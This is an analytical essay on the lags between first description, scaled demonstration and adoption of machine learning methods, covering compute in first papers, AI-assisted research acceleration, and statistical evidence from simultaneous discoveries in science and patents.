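In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati explains that the base model must already guess fairly well, since a model that never succeeds gets no signal to learn from. DeepSeek had the model make 16 attempts at each problem. The table shows how often at least one attempt would succeed if all problems were equally hard.

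| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|
| 15.6% (R1-Zero on the AIME before training) | 93% |
| 3.1% (GPT-J on grade-school problems) | 40% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% |

Real problems vary in difficulty, so a weak model can start with the easy ones, but it needs a supply of problems just beyond its present ability. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tested this with artificial problems, which let the researchers control what each model was trained on. Reinforcement learning added new ability only when the problems were difficult but not out of reach. It carried skills into other settings only if the original training had included at least a little material from those settings. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn more from the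 same compute and data.

### Could it have worked in 2020?

The best public example of a 2020 model is GPT-3. After training on worked solutions, it could solve roughly a third of grade-school math problems, so reinforcement learning would have had plenty of correct solutions to reinforce. STaR later succeeded with GPT-J, a much weaker model. Contest problems would have been much harder, because GPT-3 had no room for the long working, with checks and fresh starts, that made o1 impressive. It could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, including the question, while R1-Zero's limit was 32,768 and later twice that.

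Compute would not have been an obstacle to the reinforcement learning. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If GPT-3 had made as many, with 1,000 tokens each, generating them and learning from them would have taken about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 2 per cent of the compute originally used to train GPT-3. A laboratory could have trained a modest reasoning model for grade-school mathematics in 2020, and it would probably have attracted about as much attention as STaR did.

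A model trained with 2020's compute but 2024's knowledge would have done far better than GPT-3. Alibaba trained Qwen2-7B, the base model for Qwen2-Math-7B, on about 7 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly as much as GPT-3. After some extra mathematical text and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, it solved more than twice as many AIME problems as GPT-4o. GPT-3's designers had followed the advice of the time and trained 175 billion weights on only 300 billion tokens, and they had no comparable collection of mathematics.

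The comparison somewhat overstates what was possible in 2020, because the total leaves out the compute of a larger model that Alibaba used to write part of its mathematical text. Even so, researchers in 2020 probably had enough raw compute for a striking small demonstration. They lacked better data and a better division of compute between model size and training text, and working out both took several more years and many expensive training runs.

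## How long the gaps were and how much compute each stage took

Methods usually spread within about two years of first working at scale. The time between a method's first description and its first success at scale varied far more, from zero to 40 years.

| Method | First writing | Demonstration at scale | Adoption | First writing to demonstration | Demonstration to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
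| Backpropagation | 1970 | 2010 | Late 1980s | 40 years | Adoption came first |
| Convolutional networks | 1979 | 2012 | 2013 | 33 years | 1 year |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | 2017 | 2024–25 | 26 years | 7 to 8 years |
| Diffusion for images | 2015 | 2021 | 2022 | 6 years | 1 year |
| Transformer for language | 2017 | 2017 | 2019 | None | 2 years |
| Multi-query attention | 2019 | 2022 | About 2024, in a modified form | 3 years | About 2 years |
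| Diffusion for text | 2021 | 2026 | Not yet | 5 years | Unknown |
| Reasoning models | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2 years | Under 1 year |

Multi-query attention saves memory when a transformer generates text. Variational autoencoders are missing because they spread mainly as components of other systems, so there is no clear date when they were first demonstrated at scale. Some of the other dates are debatable. For example, convolutional networks trained by backpropagation go back only to 1987, and counting from then would cut their first lag to 25 years.

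Backpropagation is the exception to the usual order. Neural network researchers adopted it after seeing it solve toy problems, more than twenty years before deep networks trained with backpropagation alone set records. They had no good alternative for training hidden units, so they had little reason to wait for a larger test.

The first lag has become much shorter since 2010, as the compute-driven view predicts, but the number of compute doublings before a new method starts to work varies widely. At Epoch AI's estimated growth rates, training compute doubled about 23 times in the 33 years before AlexNet, 12 times in the six years before diffusion worked at scale for images, and five times between STaR and o1.

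The gaps have shortened less than they appear to in the table, because nearly every method in it has already succeeded. If a neglected paper from 2015 came into wide use in 2041, its 26-year lag would considerably raise the average for the 2010s.

### Two methods that suit large models

In a mixture-of-experts transformer, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, sends the token to the one or two with the highest scores, and combines their outputs. With 64 experts and two per token, the layer has 64 times the weights of one expert but does only about twice the computation. All the weights still have to fit in memory, usually across many chips, and tokens have to move between those chips. The router may also send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle.

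The 1991 version trained all its experts on every input, to different degrees, so it did not save this compute. If the saving is essential to the idea, then the idea was first written down in the 2010s, and most of the 26-year lag disappears. In 2017 the Google team placed experts between layers of an LSTM and ran only the selected ones. In 2021 Google researchers put the design into a transformer, the Switch Transformer, which trained about seven times as fast as an ordinary model with the same computation per token. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) give that figure in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a study from the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab). They argue that the design is worth using mainly above 10²³ FLOP, about a third of GPT-3's training compute, because smaller models gain less from it and the engineering is difficult. This would explain why developers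 took until 2024 or 2025 to adopt it widely.

Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs while generating text. The transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new one. Each attention layer has several heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights, and each head normally stores its own keys and values. In 2019 Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the transformer paper, proposed that all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values and keep only their queries separate. For a model with GPT-3's 96 layers and 96 heads per layer, this cuts the memory for 2,048 tokens from about 9.7 gigabytes to 0.1. Sharing would have saved little in the original transformer, which needed only about 0.6 megabytes for a 50-token sentence.

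Shazeer's small translation model already generated text about 12 times as fast with this change, with almost the same quality, so nobody needed a large model to discover the method or see that it worked. Adoption was still slow. Henry Josephson, an XLab researcher, attributes this to the small models of 2019, for which memory was not a major concern. A commenter under his post suspects that people didn't care much about the cost of generating text, and adds that anyone could have predicted the saving in large models by arithmetic. The method became worthwhile as models grew, and Google's PaLM and DeepMind's AlphaCode used it in 2022. Many later models use grouped-query attention, a compromise from 2023 in which small groups of heads share keys and values.

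### Compute in the first papers

Peter Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute researchers use when they introduce a method. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Matthew Barnett who helps run Mechanize. He listed 36 methods that went into the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, found the paper that introduced each one, and added up the compute of its experiments. A few of his estimates show the range:

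| Method | Year | Compute of the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Rotary embedding, a way of marking word positions | 2021 | 1 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| DeepMind's rule for dividing compute between model size and text | 2022 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts | 2024 | 1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Training a model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 4 × 10²³ FLOP |

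Vaswani and colleagues ran all their transformer experiments on one machine with eight GPUs. Eight H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, could repeat the work in an afternoon. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no compute because they do the same mathematics more efficiently, so a short test is enough to check them, though some of those tests needed more than a thousand chips at once.

Barnett then estimated that researchers could have developed about half of the methods under a compute cap equal to the amount used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP. By his figures, it was 21 of 36 methods, or 12 of 27 without the nine that needed almost no compute. About half would also have been possible with only eight H100s, which would need about a year to perform 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent of their top speed. This second result is less certain because 13 methods have no hardware estimate, including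 nine of the eleven that used the most compute. Barnett also points out that researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully, so a cap could have a smaller effect than he estimates.

The compute used in these papers, excluding methods that needed almost none, grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a plausible range of 1.9 to 3.4. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, by a factor of four to five a year, so a typical experiment in a first paper became at least 25 times smaller relative to those runs between 2017 and 2024.

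The main limitation of these figures is that they mostly leave out later validation at scale. Only some of the papers include a large test, and Barnett did not count the follow-up work that showed whether a method kept its advantage in bigger models. The transformer's 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP produced a better translation system. GPT-3 took about 7,500 times as much compute and showed what the same design could do as a general language model. A compute cap that allowed the transformer paper could still have stopped people from finding out how much the method mattered. Barnett also could not count failed experiments, which researchers rarely publish.

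### Gains that depend on scale

The XLab study seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that the largest gains needed a lot of compute. Sanderson and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million weights, changed one or more components, and measured the compute-equivalent gain over the unmodified model. A gain below 1 means the change made training less efficient.

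| Change | Gain with 50 million weights | Gain with 110 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation, which keeps numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embedding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster way of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which considers only some of the earlier tokens | 0.52 | 0.96 |

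Sanderson and colleagues classify the first two changes as useful at every scale and the last two as dependent on compute, but the experiments only weakly support this. Layer normalisation and rotary embedding lost much of their advantage in the larger model, and neither multi-query nor sparse attention had a gain above 1 at either size. The sparse attention result is also hard to reconcile with the larger model's loss, which was lower than the unmodified model's and should have given a gain above 1 by the study's definition. The commenter under Josephson's post adds that multi-query attention saves compute when a model generates text, so a test of training efficiency is a poor measure of its value.

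The large gains in the study come from other people's published results. Sanderson and colleagues estimate a gain of 20 to 50 times for the transformer and 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts. The lower figure for the transformer is based on the 2017 paper, in which the smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and the system it outperformed used 23 times as much. That system combined several networks, so the comparison favors the transformer, but the advantage was clear even in a small run. According to the commenter, researchers first found the transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention with about 10¹⁹ FLOP or less, around ten million times less than the largest runs of 2025.

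The XLab study therefore conflicts with Barnett less than it seems to. He measured the compute used to first write a method down, while the study is mainly about the compute at which a method's full advantage appears, which is closer to demonstration at scale. Proving a method important can take much more compute than writing it down. The study also says that researchers may often first identify compute-dependent methods in small experiments. Josephson's summary in Epoch AI's newsletter goes further and says that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop as well as to validate, but the evidence supports only the claim about validation.

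The distinction between a method's first description and its demonstration is less clear for recent methods. Several of the 2024 papers on Barnett's list used more than 10²³ FLOP. When a company describes a new method in the same paper as the large model built with it, the description and the demonstration have the same date and share much of their compute. Some of the growth that Barnett measured may come from this change in how companies publish.

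Researchers may also be able to do without many large tests. Tom Davidson argues this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), in response to the objection that progress depends on experiments nearly as large as the biggest training runs. He suggests that researchers might extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller share of a laboratory's compute. He also argues that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute, so there is enough compute for fewer of these near-largest experiments than there was ten years ago, yet algorithms have not improved more slowly.

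Josephson replies that even small experiments at leading laboratories now use enormous amounts of compute, much as Sevilla replied to Wentworth. Barnett's figures are consistent with both views, since the compute used in experiments has grown quickly, but more slowly than in the largest runs.

Davidson's second reply is less convincing if most measured progress comes from a few older methods whose gains grow with compute, as Gundlach and colleagues found. Researchers could then discover fewer new methods without measured progress visibly slowing. Forethought calculates from their study that, with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven.

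### Measuring adoption

Finding when half of the leading systems had adopted a method requires a list of those systems and a record of the methods each one uses. Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen made such a record in *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) for the ten largest publicly documented language models as of June 2023. They traced the origins of 26 industry methods and checked which models used each one. Google had introduced 14 of the methods, and the ten models had adopted these 55 times in total. The models had adopted OpenAI's five methods 19 times and Meta's three methods 13 times.

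These totals imply that the average method appeared in only about four of the ten models, although the list excluded any method that none of them used. Some methods are alternatives to one another, such as four ways of marking word positions, so they could not all have appeared in more than half of the models. Mixture of experts was not limited in this way, but apparently only one of the ten models, Huawei's PanGu-Σ, used it. This fits an adoption date after 2023. The ten models all came out within about two years, so they cannot show a full adoption curve. They also do not include GPT-4, whose design OpenAI kept secret.

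The record is less useful for dating when ideas were first written down. Cottier and colleagues dated each method by the earliest paper they could find through the citations in a survey and in the ten models' papers. This approach dates mixture of experts to 2017 and misses the 1991 paper. They left out weight decay, a common way of keeping weights small, because its origins might go back to 1943. They warn that their choices of methods, origins and models are somewhat arbitrary. The underlying dataset, Epoch AI's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), lists adoption by model, so other researchers could extend it to later systems.

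Citations cover far more ideas and a much longer period. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, looked for papers that attracted little attention for years and then suddenly became popular. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its peak, and measured how far the actual count fell below the line each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

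cₜ is the number of citations in year t, and ℓₜ is the height of the line. Suppose a paper has no citations in the year it is published or the next nine, then receives 50 in year ten. The line rises by five a year, so B is 5 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 225. A paper whose citations climbed steadily to 50 would have a B of zero. A paper's awakening year is the year its citations are furthest from the line.

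Ke and colleagues studied 22 million papers and found no clear boundary between delayed recognition and ordinary citation histories. One of the highest scores for delayed recognition belongs to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise data with many variables. Its "awakening year", when its citations surged, was 2002. Researchers had already been using the technique for decades, so the awakening year is a very poor estimate of when they adopted it. People often use a familiar method without citing its source, and a surge of citations may only mean that researchers in another field have discovered the paper. For about 80 per cent of the highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other fields.

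*Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives an example closer to machine learning. Robert Tibshirani's 1996 paper on the lasso, a form of regression that drops unhelpful variables, had few citations at first and many later. By contrast, a 2004 paper on least-angle regression, which offered a fast way to calculate the lasso's results, became famous almost immediately. The lasso's adoption may therefore have depended partly on a better algorithm as well as on faster computers.

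A better measure would separate papers that use a method from those that only mention it. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) did this for scientists' use of 62 language models. A language model classified the sentences around each citation, and a paper counted as an adopter only if it had used the cited model to produce its results. About a fifth of the papers that cited the models qualified (22,504 of 108,514). This share is probably too low, because the classifier found only 58 per cent of the sentences that described real use in a hand-labelled sample.

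Scientific use of models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and use of models from 2023 after about a year and a half. Part of this difference may be an illusion, as in the table of lags, because the data end in 2025 and Trišović excluded models that had not yet peaked. However, Trišović found nearly the same trend after requiring longer observation periods. The study covers models that scientists use, not methods that AI companies build into their systems, but the same approach would work for methods. For instance, researchers could classify citations of the transformer paper and find the year in which half of new language models actually used the design.

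### AI systems as researchers

In the older cases, people had the ideas and used computers to run the experiments. AI systems now do part of the research, so additional compute may also directly produce the first written descriptions of ideas. In May 2026, METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, criticised a risk report by Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

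METR examined the question again in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a second METR analysis that month, used figures published by OpenAI, whose models had begun to improve faster at predicting text. Better algorithms could explain this, but so could better training data or methods that help more as compute increases.

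Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

Faster progress would not by itself show that AI was finding new methods, because AI that writes code may shorten the wait for adoption before it produces many ideas. Much of the work of switching to a new method is writing new software. In the earlier model of that wait, with an exponent of 0.1, lowering the gain that users require from 5 to 2 cuts the delay from 11 years to about 5. Companies may also keep the new ideas they find private, in which case there is no first public description to date them by.

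How far AI researchers could speed up discovery without more compute for experiments depends on how well thinking can replace testing. Davidson uses a standard economic formula to explore this:

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the compute for experiments and L is the amount of research labour, both set to 1 today. If ρ is negative, the two inputs complement each other. As L grows without limit and K stays at 1, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −0.4, a value from studies of manufacturing, research could never exceed about six times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2, the limit is 32 times. Davidson thinks the true value is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because cleverer researchers would design better experiments, but he calls it heroic to extrapolate from factories to an enormous increase in research labour.

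Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, similarly argues that faster coding can raise a researcher's output only up to a limit if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of the researcher's time, even instant coding could at most double output. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that methods whose gains depend on scale could make compute a tighter bottleneck, because faster software progress might also require larger training runs.

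The commenter under Josephson's post guesses that a fivefold cut in compute would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if humans did the research, and about 3.5 if AI did all of it. The slowdown would be larger with AI because the cut would reduce the number of AI researchers that could run, as well as the number of experiments.

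## How mixing the dates changes the evidence from simultaneous discovery

When two groups independently discover a method within a few months of each other, the method was probably easy to find at the time. But the dates can look the same if one group built the method because it saw the other succeed, and then they are almost no evidence of how easy the discovery was. How much this confusion matters depends on how often people make the same discovery independently, which several researchers have tried to measure.

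### How often researchers repeat a discovery

In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 American academics whether anyone had ever published a discovery before they could, and more than 60 per cent said yes (*Competition in Science*, 1974). But a career includes many projects, and only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current one. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, as Clancy assumes, the risk is about 2.5 per cent for each project.

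Structural biology has better records because most journals require biologists to deposit a protein's structure in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before they will publish it. The database keeps the structure hidden until publication, usually for two to six months. Hill and Stein (2025) used the database's dates in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* to find teams that had finished the same or a very similar protein without being able to see each other's results. In 2013, for example, a team in Irvine, California, deposited the structure of an enzyme complex one week before a team in Leiden did. Of 67,297 projects between 1999 and 2017, about 5 per cent were in such a race, and about 2.9 per cent of all projects lost one.

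Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, looked for technical terms that several papers brought into that field in the same year. Clancy reports that 5.6 per cent of the new terms that stayed in use entered this way, though he thinks 2 to 3 per cent is more realistic because some of the papers shared authors. The terms included "exome" and "epigenome", which biologists in other fields already used. The figure therefore measures how often several people import a known idea at once, which is closer to adopting an idea than to writing it down for the first time.

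Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, searched for pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite side by side, as if for a single discovery. He found 10,927 pairs in a database of about 29 million papers. That is less than 0.1 per cent, but the true share must be higher because the method can only detect papers with at least five citations.

Estimates for patents vary even more. Until 2013, the United States gave a patent to the first person to invent something, and the patent office held an inquiry, called an interference, when two applicants claimed the same invention at nearly the same time. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020), in *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, collected 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides this number by 6.3 million successful applications and gets 0.02 per cent. Kingston (2004) put the number of interferences at about 200 a year, which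 would raise the share only to about 0.05 per cent.

IPWatchdog's *How Patent Races Impact Innovation* (2020), written by a co-author of the study it describes, reports that 10 to 11 per cent of patents were in a race with another application for the same invention. The share was 16 per cent in computing and 5 per cent in biotechnology, where companies may avoid races by buying competitors or leaving a field.

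These two estimates differ by a factor of about 500, mainly because they measure different things. An interference required nearly identical claims, filing dates close together, and an examiner who noticed the overlap. The study of patent races used applications that the patent office had rejected for lack of novelty, a much looser standard. The rate of multiples depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count as the same.

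### Ideas that people expect to matter

Clancy concludes that multiples are fairly common when researchers can tell in advance that an idea will be important, and rare otherwise. The best evidence again comes from proteins. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each structure would receive, using only facts available before anyone started work on it, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More promising proteins attracted more teams. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

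In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein say this happens because the projects with the greatest potential draw the most competitors. Stein (2021) reports that teams also finish these structures faster and do lower-quality work on them. In a subsample of results good enough for the three leading journals, the chance of losing a race was 8.1 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent.

Small differences in the yearly chance that somebody else makes a discovery add up. If that chance is 2 to 3 per cent, Clancy calculates a 54 to 67 per cent chance that nobody else will have made the discovery after 20 years. With a yearly chance of 10 per cent, the figure falls to 12 per cent.

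Long periods of isolation also suggest that ordinary ideas are rediscovered independently at a low rate. During the First World War, scientists on the two sides largely stopped reading each other's work, and citations to enemy work fell by 85 per cent relative to their pre-war share. The two groups drifted towards different topics instead of making the same discoveries separately. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve, although Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on similar problems. The most important ideas may have crossed the border anyway, so these cases are weaker evidence about them.

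Clancy thinks the ideas most at risk of having no second discoverer are those that turn out to be important but did not look important beforehand. Many machine learning methods fit this description. Few people in 1991 had reason to search for mixture of experts, and few in 2015 had reason to search for diffusion models. A demonstration at scale makes a method's importance obvious, but it also makes the method famous, so nobody can discover it independently afterwards. Independent discovery may therefore be rare for most of the period when we can observe it.

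### The chance of a second discovery

A simple model shows how much a multiple should change our minds. Let λ be an idea's discovery rate, in independent discoveries per year. Let w be the delay, in years, between the first discovery and the moment when other researchers hear of it. If discoveries occur at random and at a steady rate, then:

chance of a second discovery during the delay = 1 − e^(−λw)

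Suppose the delay is half a year. At λ = 0.05, or one discovery every 20 years on average, the chance of another discovery during the delay is 2.5 per cent. At λ = 2, or two discoveries a year, it is 63 per cent. A true multiple is therefore about 25 times as likely at the high rate, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should be about 96 per cent sure of the high one after seeing one.

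Ideas with only one discoverer are also evidence about the rate. At the low rate, 97.5 per cent of ideas would have no second discoverer during the delay, compared with 37 per cent at the high rate, so each such idea favours the low rate by about 2.6 to 1. Between three and four of them offset the evidence from one multiple. Ten multiples are therefore no evidence for the high rate if about 33 comparable ideas had one discoverer each. This matters because Ogburn and Thomas did not count ideas with one discoverer.

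The strength of the evidence also depends on the delay.

| Delay | Chance of a multiple at λ = 0.05 | Chance at λ = 2 | Odds in favour of the high rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.5% | 18% | 36 to 1 |
| 0.5 years | 2.5% | 63% | 25 to 1 |
| 1.5 years | 7.2% | 95% | 13 to 1 |
| 10 years | 39% | Nearly 100% | 2.5 to 1 |

The first row is probably closest to machine learning, where researchers often post papers online as soon as they finish them. In that row, even at the high rate, 82 per cent of ideas would have only one discoverer, much as Merton supposed. The third row matches the 18 months for which the American patent office usually keeps an application secret. The last row applies to a paper that nobody reads. If somebody repeats its discovery within ten years, that hardly helps us choose between the two rates, because ten years is long enough for a second discovery even at the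 low rate.

More secrecy can therefore lead to more simultaneous discoveries even when ideas are no easier to find. *For Money or Glory?* (Hong and Walsh, 2008) compared surveys of mathematicians, physicists and experimental biologists from 1966 and 1998. The share who did not feel safe discussing their current work with everyone in their area rose from 49 to 72 per cent. In contrast, *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) found that publishing patents reduces the overlap between inventions.

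We can also use the formula to estimate the discovery rate from the chance of losing a race. If results in structural biology stay hidden for four months, a 2.9 per cent chance of losing implies a discovery rate of about 0.09 a year. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, their average guess of the chance for a very promising project was 27 per cent, which implies a rate of about 0.9 a year. Some of the difference arises because the question was about an unusually good project, and the biologists may have had looser kinds of overlap in mind. But their guess was more than three times the 8.1 per cent that Hill and Stein measured for comparable projects. Researchers' sense that an idea is "in the air" is probably not a reliable measure of the discovery rate.

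### Copies counted as discoveries

Now suppose the second group saw the first one succeed and copied its method. Groups copy successful methods whether those methods were hard or easy to find, so the pair is about equally likely at either rate. The correct odds are close to 1 to 1, but anyone who mistakes the copy for an independent discovery will use 25 to 1.

The error grows quickly because odds from separate cases multiply. Ten copies miscounted as multiples would seem to favour the high rate by 25¹⁰ (about 95 trillion) to 1, when they are almost no evidence at all. Someone could easily compile such a list from the dates when companies adopted well-known methods. For example, seven other developers released reasoning models within nine months of OpenAI's o1-preview.

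Even a modest doubt about whether the second discovery was independent greatly weakens the evidence. Suppose that, when there is no independent second discovery, there is still a 10 per cent chance of a copy that looks like one. An apparent multiple then has a 67 per cent chance of appearing at the high rate and a 12 per cent chance at the low rate, so the odds fall from 25:1 to about 5.5:1. If the chance of such a copy is 50 per cent, they fall to 1.6:1. Finding out what the second group knew is often more useful than establishing the two dates more exactly.

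Hill and Stein found direct signs of borrowing among teams that had collected their data but not finished when a rival's structure came out. These teams became about 8 percentage points more likely to use a technique that takes a similar known structure as a template. They also took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams that lost after depositing their results. Some of them evidently relied on others' work to solve a protein they had chosen independently.

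The patent office tried to exclude copies by letting two pending applications interfere only if the applicants had filed them within three months of each other. This makes copying from a published patent unlikely, but people can also learn about an invention in other ways. Ganguli and colleagues describe a case from Irvine in which a team at the company Allergan and Larry Blake, who had recently been a consultant there, both found that an electrical discharge helped to attach the side struts of an artificial eye lens. According to an employee, anyone could walk in and out of Allergan's laboratory building.

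The dispute also depended on which date counted. Allergan's team had the idea in 1985 but did not have a working version until December 1987. Blake had both the idea and a working version in August 1987. Allergan was therefore about two years ahead by the date of the idea, but Blake was four months ahead by the date of the working version. The judges gave Blake priority because Allergan's team could not show that it had worked steadily on the invention.

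### Clusters that a single date hides

Historians make the opposite mistake when they record only the first time someone wrote an idea down. Suppose the first paper is obscure, and many years later at least three groups rediscover its method within two years. The expected number of discoveries in two years is 0.1 at the low rate and 4 at the high rate. The chance of three or more is 0.00015 at the low rate and 0.76 at the high rate, so the cluster favours the high rate by about 5,000 to 1. Giving only the first paper's date leaves out this evidence, and readers may even conclude that the idea was equally easy to find all along.

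The figure of 5,000 to 1 is too high if someone searched a long record for its busiest two years, because a cluster could begin at many points in 25 years. At the low rate, the chance of three discoveries within any two years of that period is about 0.6 per cent, nearly 40 times as high as for two years chosen in advance. Such a cluster would still be good evidence that the rate had risen, but a historian should say how it was found.

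Some discoveries are also never published. About 15 per cent of the projects that lost a race in structural biology never led to a paper, and Hill and Stein could count them only because the field's database releases results after a year even if they are unpublished. Machine learning has no equivalent database. A researcher who gets a method working and then finds it in someone else's new paper will often just use that paper, so nobody counts the second discovery.

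### Other causes of a high discovery rate

A high discovery rate does not by itself show that compute was responsible. We can think of the rate as the number of people working on a problem multiplied by each person's chance of solving it in a given year. Five people with a 1 per cent chance each give a rate of 0.05, and 40 people with a 5 per cent chance each give a rate of 2. Cheaper compute may raise each person's chance, but so may a new paper, a large data set or free software. Fashion can increase the number of people working on the problem.

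In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, Bikard gives two examples from outside computing. More than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 because the need was obvious. In the nineteenth century, several scientists discovered the principle of energy conservation. Bikard attributes this to scientific advances, a general interest in engines, and a school of philosophy popular in German-speaking countries.

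Shared knowledge seems to matter a lot for patents. Ganguli and colleagues found that rival inventors in an interference were 1.4 to 4.0 times as likely as comparable pairs of inventors to live in the same area. They also lived closer together than inventors who cited one another's patents, which suggests that some of the shared knowledge spread through conversation. Bell and Gray, whose telephones appear in the Mechanize essay, had read the same essential sources and were both working on how to send several telegraph messages along one wire.

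Painter and colleagues found no such geographical pattern in evolutionary medicine. They classified 19 of 22 simultaneous papers as independent, and the researchers who wrote them were no closer together than those who wrote similar papers. But the study covered only five terms, and the ideas behind those terms were already in print, so researchers could learn of the ideas without hearing about them from neighbours. Painter and colleagues tested for independence by checking for shared authors and for citations between the papers, so two groups that had heard the same conference talk would have counted as independent.

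A few years after Bikard began studying simultaneous discovery, he learned that several other teams were measuring it in patents and protein databases. All of them relied on large digital records, which had become easier to search as computers became cheaper. Someone could cite this coincidence as an example of compute producing ideas, but it is just as reasonable to credit the records themselves or renewed interest in an old question.

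### A test that could single out compute

Comparing ideas that need a lot of compute with ideas that need little would help to separate these causes. Researchers in the same field read the same papers, use the same software and follow the same fashions, which should raise the discovery rate for all the ideas they work on. Cheaper compute should raise it much more for the ideas that need a lot of compute.

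A researcher running this test would first choose a set of ideas without looking at how many people had discovered each one. They would then estimate the least compute needed for a convincing first experiment on each idea, ideally by repeating the experiment, and the year when an ordinary laboratory could afford that much. Next, they would pair each idea that needs a lot of compute with one from the same field that needs very little. Finally, they would count independent discoveries of each idea before and after the year when the compute-heavy one became affordable to test, leaving out any period when the idea was already well known.

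The figures in this example are invented. They cover 20 ideas of each kind, for five years before compute became affordable and five years after.

| Ideas | Discoveries before | Discoveries after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need a lot of compute | 5 | 60 | 12 times |
| Need little compute | 10 | 40 | 4 times |

The ideas that need little compute suggest that shared causes made discovery four times as frequent. Compute could then explain the remaining factor of three for the other ideas. But there were so few discoveries before the change that the 95 per cent confidence interval for that factor runs from about 1 to 9. Even 115 independent discoveries would barely be enough to detect an effect of compute, and the well-known cases of multiple discovery in machine learning include far fewer.

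The dates must be when each idea was first written down, because demonstrations at scale use a lot of compute by definition. Peter Barnett's list of methods would be a useful place to start, since some of them needed almost no compute, but he did not check whether other people had found each one independently.

Even with good data, the comparison would have two weaknesses. Cheaper compute attracts people to a field, and some of them will discover ideas that need very little compute. The comparison would count this as a shared cause and so underestimate compute's total effect. It could also overestimate the effect if something else that mainly helps large experiments arrived at about the same time as cheaper compute. ImageNet, for example, arrived shortly before GPUs became standard for image recognition.

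### Famous ideas and loose descriptions

People search old journals for forerunners of backpropagation, but hardly anyone does so for a method that failed. Suppose famous and obscure methods are equally likely to have a forgotten second discoverer, but historians find 90 per cent of these discoverers for famous methods and only 10 per cent for obscure ones. Famous methods will then seem nine times as likely to have had a second discoverer, although the true rates are the same.

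This bias could explain part of the link between multiples and importance. For instance, Clancy cites evidence that patent examiners are more likely to reject a later application because of an earlier patent if that patent is valuable, but examiners may know the valuable patents better. The evidence from proteins is harder to dismiss, because Hill and Stein estimated each protein's promise from facts known before the work began, and the database includes obscure structures as well as famous ones. Clancy's conclusion is probably right, but the difference between important and ordinary ideas may be smaller in reality than in the histories.

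Searching for forerunners also adds earlier dates to the record. If historians find another early text in each decade they examine, a late burst of discoveries can look like slow, steady progress.

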